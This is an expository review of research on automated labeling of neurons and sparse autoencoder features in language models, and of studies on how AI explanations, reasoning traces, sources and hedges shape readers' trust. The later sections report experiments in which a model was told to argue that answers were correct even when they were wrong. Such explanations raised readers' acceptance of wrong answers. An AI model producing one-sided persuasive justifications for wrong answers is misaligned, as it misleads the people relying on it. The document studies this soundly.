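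Suppose 1% of the photographs in a large collection show pets and another 1% show other animals. Over the whole collection, the pets neuron has a correlation of 1 with the label "pet" and 0.70 with "animal". Now suppose the labels are scored on only 50 photographs, 25 that activate the neuron strongly and 25 chosen at random. The label "animal" is wrong only on photographs of other animals, and there is a 78% chance that the 25 random photographs include none. If so, both labels match the neuron perfectly and score 1.

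Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern with samples of this size. For simulated neurons that respond to 10% of inputs, doubling the labels lowered the top-and-random correlation 93% of the time. This fell to 23% for neurons that respond to 1% of inputs, and to 0.1% for those that respond to one in 10,000. A label that is too broad therefore passes more easily when the concept is rare. They note that researchers can still oversample strong activations if they correct for it in the score.

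A stronger labeling model would not fix a test that contains no counterexamples. Leo Gao, one of Bills' co-authors, noticed during the original project that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

Labeling a feature from only its strongest activations can also make the label too narrow. EleutherAI compared labels written from a feature's top examples with labels written from examples across its whole range. The labels from top examples fit the strongest activations but missed weaker ones. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow. A labeler given only top activations can make either mistake. It can choose the broad label because it has no examples where "stop" leaves the feature inactive, or the narrow one if the strongest activations all happen to follow "don't".

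*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that weaker activations also matter, because a neuron's influence on the network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. It proposes labels that are weighted sums, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet". These are less clear-cut than a single word, but they predict how strongly the neuron will respond as well as whether it will.

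### Why generated examples favor narrow labels

Another way to test a label is to have a model create new inputs that fit it. The label scores well if these texts or images activate the unit much more than ordinary ones do. This method solves the problem of rare counterexamples, because a model asked for animals will readily produce a bear.

But the method checks only whether things that fit the label activate the unit, which is what precision measures. The mean activation difference is the average activation on generated inputs minus the average on ordinary ones. Suppose the pets neuron has an activation of 1 on dogs and cats and 0 on everything else, and 1% of ordinary photographs show a dog or a cat. Generated pictures of dogs would all activate it, so "dog" would score 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. "Pet" could score no higher, and if the generator drew an occasional goldfish, it would score lower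 than "dog", even though "pet" is the correct label and "dog" is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the comparison group. Researchers usually treat all ordinary inputs as if they did not fit the label, although some of them do. The list of matching inputs is therefore incomplete, as in the missing labels test. To keep these gaps from distorting the results, researchers choose metrics that barely change when labels are missing, but such metrics cannot detect a label that is too narrow.

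*SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a system for labeling features and compares its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as instructions for web development, but texts generated from that label did not activate the feature at all. The new label names the programming language Dart and some of its objects, and texts generated from it activated the feature strongly. For another feature, the system replaced the label "third-person singular verbs" with a narrower one, the word "Hates" in film titles.

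Both new labels are far more specific, and they are clear improvements because the old ones produced no activations. However, the evidence shows only that text matching each label activates the feature, not that other text doesn't. Texts about Dart cannot show whether the first feature also responds to another programming language, and film titles containing "Hates" cannot show what else activates the second. Finding out would require collecting ordinary texts that activate each feature and checking whether the label covers them.

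### Labels that scored at least 0.8

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of check on 300 labels chosen at random from Bills and colleagues' best results, the about 1,700 GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then counted how many activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

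Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56, so a typical label was both too broad and too narrow. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated on part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled as responding to color words, activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

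The labels still did far better than random ones, which scored an F1 of 0.00 when Huang and colleagues shuffled them among neurons. Their cut-off was also strict, because they counted any activation above 0. GPT-4 wrote the labels from each neuron's strongest activations, so some of the missing recall probably comes from weak activations it wasn't shown. But a reader can't tell from the label "days of the week" that it describes only the strongest activations.

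Among these 300 labels, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1, so a user has no reason to think a label that scored 0.95 is more faithful than one that scored 0.82. The correlation is weak partly because all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1. Over the whole network, the score may well separate good labels from bad ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to sampling. Each original score came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", which gives the label a precision of 0.5. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

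The wording of the labels also makes them hard to test. More than 30% of the labels in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Other labels name a broad class and then a narrow one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a question mark should activate this neuron, even though the word "specifically" makes the label look exact. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English because each statement would have only one meaning.

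### Searching for counterexamples

If random texts seldom expose a label that is too broad, researchers can look for texts that are more likely to. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that do not activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, a sentence about a bus stop could distinguish the label "stop" from the correct one, while a random sentence could not do so if, as is likely, it did not contain the word.

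Ma and colleagues report that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and miss features that respond to several unrelated things. Testing on similar sentences exposed biases in those methods. They also built each label from separate components instead of a single phrase, and had the labeler revise it repeatedly using a branching search through alternatives. Both changes improved the labels. With separate components, a researcher can test and discard one part of a label without giving up the rest.

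Other systems work in a similar way. OpenAI found that GPT-4's labels scored higher after the model proposed possible counterexamples and revised the labels based on how the neuron responded to them. *SAGE* (2025) keeps several candidate labels for each feature and refines them over many rounds of testing. EleutherAI tried taking counterexamples from neighboring features (those with similar directions inside the model), but did not fully account for neighbors that are active on the same text.

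Counterexamples can also show that a label is entirely wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that supposedly represent reasoning. They had a language model construct texts without reasoning that might activate a feature, and texts with reasoning that might not. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The label "reasoning" is broad, and it is attractive because it seems to identify the part of the model that thinks. A test limited to the features' strongest activations would not have ruled it out.

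### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only which inputs activate a unit, not what the model does with the unit's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might cause the next word to start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations between runs. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They tried this with groups of neurons labeled for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though they did somewhat better on numbers.

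Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test inputs had much larger effects, so the concepts were present in the network, but the labels were a poor guide to where. Even so, the effects came from hundreds of neurons together, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. A crisp label on one neuron can make it seem to do a job by itself, when it may be one of many small contributors.

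Some units have outputs that are easier to describe than their inputs. EleutherAI found a feature that activates on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, so any accurate label of its inputs would be vague. But the feature makes the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and "herself" next, and the labeling model wrote a clear description once it had that information. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores labels by how well they describe the effect of changing the feature. This score identified explanations for features that input-based methods miss.

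Liu and Deng looked for such features in the weights, without running the model on any text. They picked out features that push the model toward a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". To test this effect, they switched off 100 of these features in each of several layers and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. In 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than when they switched off a comparison feature of matched strength. The label "trust" is as short and specific as any that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2, but Liu and Deng had tested what it implies about the model's output.

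## Labels for features that have no clear meaning

The pets neuron had a correct label, even if some metrics could not identify it. Many real units may not have one. Some respond to several unrelated things, and others to inputs with nothing obvious in common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen features of Google's language model Gemma 3 27B by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. They found no coherent pattern for 155 of the features (77.5%). The other 45 had a pattern, but only 23 of those, about one in nine of the full sample, had an accurate label on Neuronpedia. All 200 features came from one layer and the researchers relied on their own judgment, so these shares could be quite different for other layers or other raters.

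### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

These features come from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers think that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in representing several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these concepts apart. It takes the activations x of one layer and calculates

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

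Here z is a list of feature activations, often 30 or more times as long as x, and f sets most of them to 0. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, but training does not measure whether a person could interpret it.

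### Prompts that forbid hedging

Some labeling systems require a firm answer whatever the feature does. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) study how a language model's features change when developers train it to handle images. To label a feature, they show GPT-4o mini up to five images, with accompanying text, that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o mini must complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." based on consistent patterns, and is told to "be specific; no hedging". The output has a single field for the description. GPT-4o mini could write "no consistent pattern" in it, but the prompt does not offer that option and its wording discourages it. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use the same prompt in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, but the two teams largely overlap, so this is not evidence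 that the practice is widespread.

The instruction requires labels to be both specific and confidently stated, which makes them easier to test. Huang and colleagues found that phrases such as "related to" made GPT-4's labels hard to test, and "facing direction relations", one of the labels GPT-4o mini produced, is much easier to check than "possibly something spatial". But a labeler that is not allowed to hedge will sound equally confident whether the five samples share an obvious pattern or almost nothing.

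Both papers express the uncertainty as a number instead. A model looks at random samples and new samples that activate the feature, and decides whether each "reasonably matches" the description. The F1 score of these decisions is a "lightweight proxy for description confidence". The label "facing direction relations" scored 0.8, and "top of relations" 0.7.

An F1 of 0.7 does not mean the label has a 70% chance of being right. If half of the test samples activate the feature, a description vague enough to match every sample would score 0.67, as "animal" did for the pets neuron. Random samples are also easy to tell apart from spatial ones, so "spatial relations" might score as well as "facing direction relations" even if the feature responds only to facing direction.

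Little in either paper depends on these labels, however. Batra and colleagues call the labeling a "qualitative validation layer" and review the labels lightly by hand. Their main evidence comes from removing features. In PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, removing one of ten selected features lowered accuracy on questions about a matching spatial relation by an average of 12.3 points, while accuracy on general visual questions barely changed. Removing one of ten random features lowered spatial accuracy by an average of only 0.5 points. The selected features were the ones with the largest effects, which exaggerates the contrast, but even the smallest of their drops (6.9 points) was well above the largest drop for a random feature (2.0). Even if GPT-4o mini had described some of the selected features wrongly, these results would still show that the features matter for spatial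 questions.

### A filter for specific labels

Meng and colleagues also favor specific labels, but as training data. They train a language model to label a feature directly from its decoder direction, without seeing any texts that activate it. This requires thousands of correctly labeled features, and their check of 200 features had shown that most Neuronpedia labels were unsuitable.

They therefore use another language model as a judge. It reads a label and up to 12 texts, with the most strongly activating token marked in each, and gives three ratings:

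- consistency, from 1 to 5, for how far the marked tokens share one meaning or function;
- specificity, from 1 to 5, for how precisely the label describes that pattern, with labels such as "sentence endings" normally limited to 2;
- coverage, the share of texts in which the label fits the marked token.

To pass the first round, a label needs ratings of at least 3 for consistency and 3 for specificity, and at least 75% coverage. A second round uses up to eight texts and raises these minimums to 4, 4 and 87.5% (seven of eight texts). For the strictest test sets, both ratings must be 5. Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that the labels generally fit.

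This is a better way to get specific labels than forbidding hedges, because a precise label still fails if the texts do not support it. But the filter removes the features that are hardest to label. In the second round, the judge must give a low rating to a list that combines different meanings, even if every text matches something on the list, so an accurate label for a feature with two unrelated meanings would fail.

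The trained labeler also gets no training examples where the right answer is "no clear pattern". Given any decoder direction, it completes the phrase "The target concept is:" in at most 15 tokens. When Meng and colleagues gave it two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, it produced "love of coffee". They take this as a sign that the labeler can combine meanings. It also suggests that when a single feature has two unrelated meanings, the labeler might merge them into one neat concept that the feature does not represent.

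In the best configuration, the labeler's answers agreed with the Neuronpedia labels for 52.3% to 80.5% of features, depending on the test set. All of these features had passed the filter, so the figures don't measure how the labeler handles features that didn't. The standard for agreement is also generous, because a broader or narrower concept counts. For example, "animal" would agree with "pet". Meng and colleagues advise against treating the labeler's output as verified without independent checks.

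### Labels for networks with random weights

A score can show that a unit has no describable pattern. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o mini describe 100 neurons of a language model and then use each description to decide which of 20 new texts activate the neuron. Half of the texts did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. GPT-4o mini described the neurons of an ordinary model, but its average accuracy with those descriptions was only 0.565. For a model designed so that few neurons are active at a time, the average was 0.866.

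High scores are harder to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the model randomization test to feature labels. They took Pythia language models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
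- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the learned vectors that represent each token left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which each token gets a new random vector every time it appears.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. Each label was then scored by having the same model judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

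In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Label scores are therefore worst at distinguishing trained from randomized versions of larger models, which people most want to understand.

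The control suggests that random networks do so well because they represent a word in much the same way each time it appears. The numbers they produce for "violet" are meaningless, but they are consistent enough for an autoencoder to learn a feature for the word. In the control, the word gets a new vector at every appearance, so the autoencoder has no stable pattern to learn. Heap and colleagues also use simplified models to show that random layers can preserve this kind of structure in their input, and may even strengthen it, but they do not settle which effect matters more in real models.

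A label such as "the word 'violet'" can be accurate for a feature in a random network, because the feature does activate on that word. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps, which can look alike for trained and untrained networks because both maps are correct. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may faithfully capture the simple computation that a random network performs. They conclude that a high average score does not show that the features reflect anything the model has learned, but they do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless.

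They also found that trained and randomized models differ in the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens. A feature that activates only on "violet" has an entropy of 0. In trained models, entropy rose from earlier to later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas. In randomized models it did not, and it tended to be lower overall. The features with the narrowest triggers are the easiest to label crisply, and they were more typical of the randomized models, which had learned nothing.

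### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomize the autoencoder rather than the language model. They compare ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder weights stay random, and training can adjust only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

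GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each autoencoder and used each label to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. Label accuracy averaged 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with nearly fixed decoder directions (0.87 in the paper's abstract). With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The table shows how the same type of autoencoder did on three other tests.

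| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is the share of variance in the layer's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The next column is the accuracy of predicting a property, such as a review's sentiment, from the single most relevant feature, where chance is 0.5. The last column measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that the city's language is French.

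Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current metrics cannot show that features are meaningful. Their evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. The main comparison uses the best of the three baselines on each test, and no single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every test. The fully trained versions did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on concept prediction and editing, across several layers, models and types of autoencoder. The label scores come from a single run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is meaningful.

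The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot. More importantly, a label describes which inputs activate a feature, which depends on the encoder. The encoder was free to learn in both baselines that restrict the decoder, so good labels for these features are not labels for random features.

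The random encoder is the relevant baseline for labels, and scores did fall there. But luck cannot explain the 30% of features that scored above 0.7, because someone guessing on 100 texts would get 70 or more right less than once in 10,000 attempts. A random direction in a trained model's activations sometimes picks out inputs that have something in common. The labeler can accurately describe what they share, but that doesn't mean the model uses the direction.

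A simulation in the same paper supports the more general warning. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present these results as criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and recommend that anyone proposing a new type report its scores next to those of the three baselines.

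### Several meanings, or none

A labeler that must give one description of a feature with two meanings will probably describe only one of them. Suppose a feature activates equally often on cats and on the fronts of cars. If half of the test examples activate the feature and none of the inactive examples shows a cat, the label "cats" is correct for all the inactive examples and half of the active ones. Its accuracy is 0.75, although it misses half of what the feature responds to. With three equally common meanings, a label for one of them would still score 0.67.

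One remedy is to let a label list several meanings. PRISM, a labeling method from 2025, does this, and the labels Ma and colleagues build from separate components also allow it. But a long enough list will fit any set of examples after the fact, which is presumably why Meng and colleagues give lists lower scores. Testing each item separately on new examples would be fairer. This should reject a list of coincidences but accept "cats or the fronts of cars" if both halves predict activation.

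Another remedy is to let labelers answer "no clear pattern". The first round of Meng and colleagues' filter does something similar. The judge rates consistency without regard to the label, and a rating of 1 means that the marked tokens are mostly unrelated. A catalog could publish that rating in place of a label. Heap and colleagues' control would be a good test of whether a labeler uses the option properly, since a labeler that keeps finding clear patterns in features learned from noise must be inventing them. The answer should also describe only the inputs that activate a feature, not its effect on the output. EleutherAI found a feature that activated on a jumble of function words but had a clear effect on which pronoun came next.

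### Controlling false discoveries

With enough features, some useless labels will score well by chance. On a test with 20 examples, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, a useless label has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, a score of 0.75 or higher. The autoencoders that Meng and colleagues use have about 262,000 features. If every label were useless, around 5,400 would score that well.

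Geneticists face the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once, and they often respond by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything they report. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies one such method, Model-X knockoffs, to features of Pythia 70M. The aim is to find the features that carry information about whether a movie review is positive or negative:

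1. Record the activations of the 512 most active features on 4,096 sentences from reviews.
2. Generate a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but is created without using the reviews' ratings.
3. Fit one model that predicts the rating from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights toward 0.
4. For each feature j, subtract the size of its knockoff's weight from the size of its own, and call the result Wⱼ.
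5. Keep every feature for which Wⱼ is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and q is the target false discovery rate.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t therefore estimates how many win by that much through luck. With q set to 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and kept 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost by 0.158 or more.

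Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. A feature for kingfishers could have a clear meaning and still be useless for judging movie reviews. The 10% target also does not guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false, because it is an average over repeated use of the procedure. Even that average depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, but a sparse feature's activation is often exactly 0, and one of the strongest features in the study is active only about 5% of the time.

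The procedure also doesn't test labels. It can support the claim that a feature carries information about sentiment, but the feature would pass just as easily if its label were "film titles". To control false discoveries among labels, researchers would have to apply a correction to the label scores. Batra and colleagues already use a simpler correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when they choose which features to study, but not when they label them. Testing each label on more examples would also help. With 100 examples per label, as in Korznikov and colleagues' study, a useless label has less than a one in three million chance of scoring 0.75 or higher.

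## Readers judging AI answers with and without explanations

Someone who asks a language model a hard question usually has only the answer and its explanation to go on when deciding whether to believe it. Written explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. It is harder to say how much of this effect comes from the explanation looking decisive, because many experiments compare different kinds of explanation, or an explanation with none, rather than varying decisiveness alone. They also test whether readers can tell that an answer is correct, not whether the explanation is faithful.

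### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted readers who could follow an argument in physics, chemistry or mathematics but could not solve the problem themselves, since people who can check an answer don't need the explanation. Each person saw eight problems, four with wrong AI answers, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

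The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots show;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation by another model, DeepSeek V3, whose instructions were to explain why the answer is correct, even when it was not;
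- the answer with a two-sided explanation, also by V3, giving reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
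| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |

Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations raised readers' acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 4. Two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7.

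### Comparing the paper's claims with its results

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results contradict this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, but accepted wrong ones at practically the same rate. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a simple measure of how well people told them apart, was as large for traces as for two-sided explanations. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues say only two-sided explanations did both.

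The paper's main measure adds to the confusion. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept a fraction a_R of right answers and a_W of wrong ones, and the AI is right a fraction p of the time, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)\,a_W}{(1-p)\,a_W + p\,a_R}$$

Accepting more right answers lowers false trust, even if readers also accept more wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, readers accepted more of both than with the answer alone, and false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%.

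Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when readers saw only the answer, with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these readers did not know enough to judge the answer. Yet in their introduction they state the opposite, that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone.

Most of these differences could also be due to chance, because each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 18 points for the 4-point rise in accepted wrong answers, and from −21 to 7 for the 7-point fall with two-sided explanations. Only the rises in accepted right answers with traces and with one-sided explanations would have intervals entirely above zero, and the interval for one-sided explanations would start at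 less than 1 point. The real intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and a trusting person may have accepted most of the answers. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. They would have needed roughly 650 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point rise.

The case for two-sided explanations also depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that was right half the time, readers judged about 60% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 58% with one-sided ones. Two-sided explanations make readers more skeptical, which is an advantage when half the answers are wrong. If readers kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, one-sided explanations would do better once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers would judge 71% of answers correctly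 with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. Those acceptance rates would probably change, though, if readers knew the AI was more reliable.

It is also unclear why two-sided explanations helped, if they did. V3 could write 250 words for each side, so these explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones. The reasons for doubt were also not always evidence of an error. In the paper's example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and V3's case against the answer was largely a list of mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step. A list like this could make readers hesitate over correct and incorrect answers alike. It could also reassure them if they notice how weak the case is.

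### Which explanations readers found helpful

After each judgment, readers reported whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 57% of the reasoning traces. Yet V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer. The traces came from R1 and preceded its answers, though they may not describe its computation faithfully.

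Plausibility probably explains the ratings. A one-sided explanation is a tidy argument of up to 250 words, while the trace in the paper's example is much longer and includes expressions of doubt and several checks of the same point.

Readers who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% but judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues conclude that people become worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. But readers judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

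Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were also wrong, so a trace that is hard to follow may be a sign that the answer is wrong. This would help explain why traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. One-sided explanations hide this sign, because V3 argued for every answer it received.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment provides better evidence that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. For each question, ChatGPT had written one explanation for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Some responses also had links to sources.

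| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and 7 points when it was wrong (rough 95% interval 2 to 11), so explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

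Sources had a more useful effect. When an answer had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts just under half of South Americans in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and their questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

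The two population figures in the Brazil example make the explanation look authoritative, but they also let a reader find the error with simple division. An explanation that said only that Brazil is by far the most populous country in South America would have been consistent with the wrong answer.

### Longer and more detailed text

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of AI responses. Participants read AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

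People rated answers with short explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with none, and answers with long explanations as more likely still. The longer text did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses.

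This experiment does not fully separate length from content, because longer explanations also contain more reasons and details. But if those details had been informative, the AUC should have risen.

The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers contained information about accuracy that readers did not get. In a separate experiment with unmodified explanations, readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

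There is less evidence about the effect of specific details. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI responses, one based on relevant documents and the other on poorer documents or none. Participants often preferred the weaker response when it seemed clearer, more detailed or more practical, and in their comments they praised concrete examples, accurate or not. Because the responses differed in many ways, these comments do not show the effect of details alone.

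Łajewska and Balog then added truthful notes about each response, for example that its claims could not be traced to any source. With the notes, people trusted the better response more in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84. This is encouraging, but the notes made it almost obvious which response to choose. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

### "I'm not sure, but"

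Stated confidence is easier to vary without changing the rest of the text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong, while a fourth had no AI. One of the three groups saw ordinary answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

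| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy, compared with an AI that didn't hedge. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did slightly worse than those who had no AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

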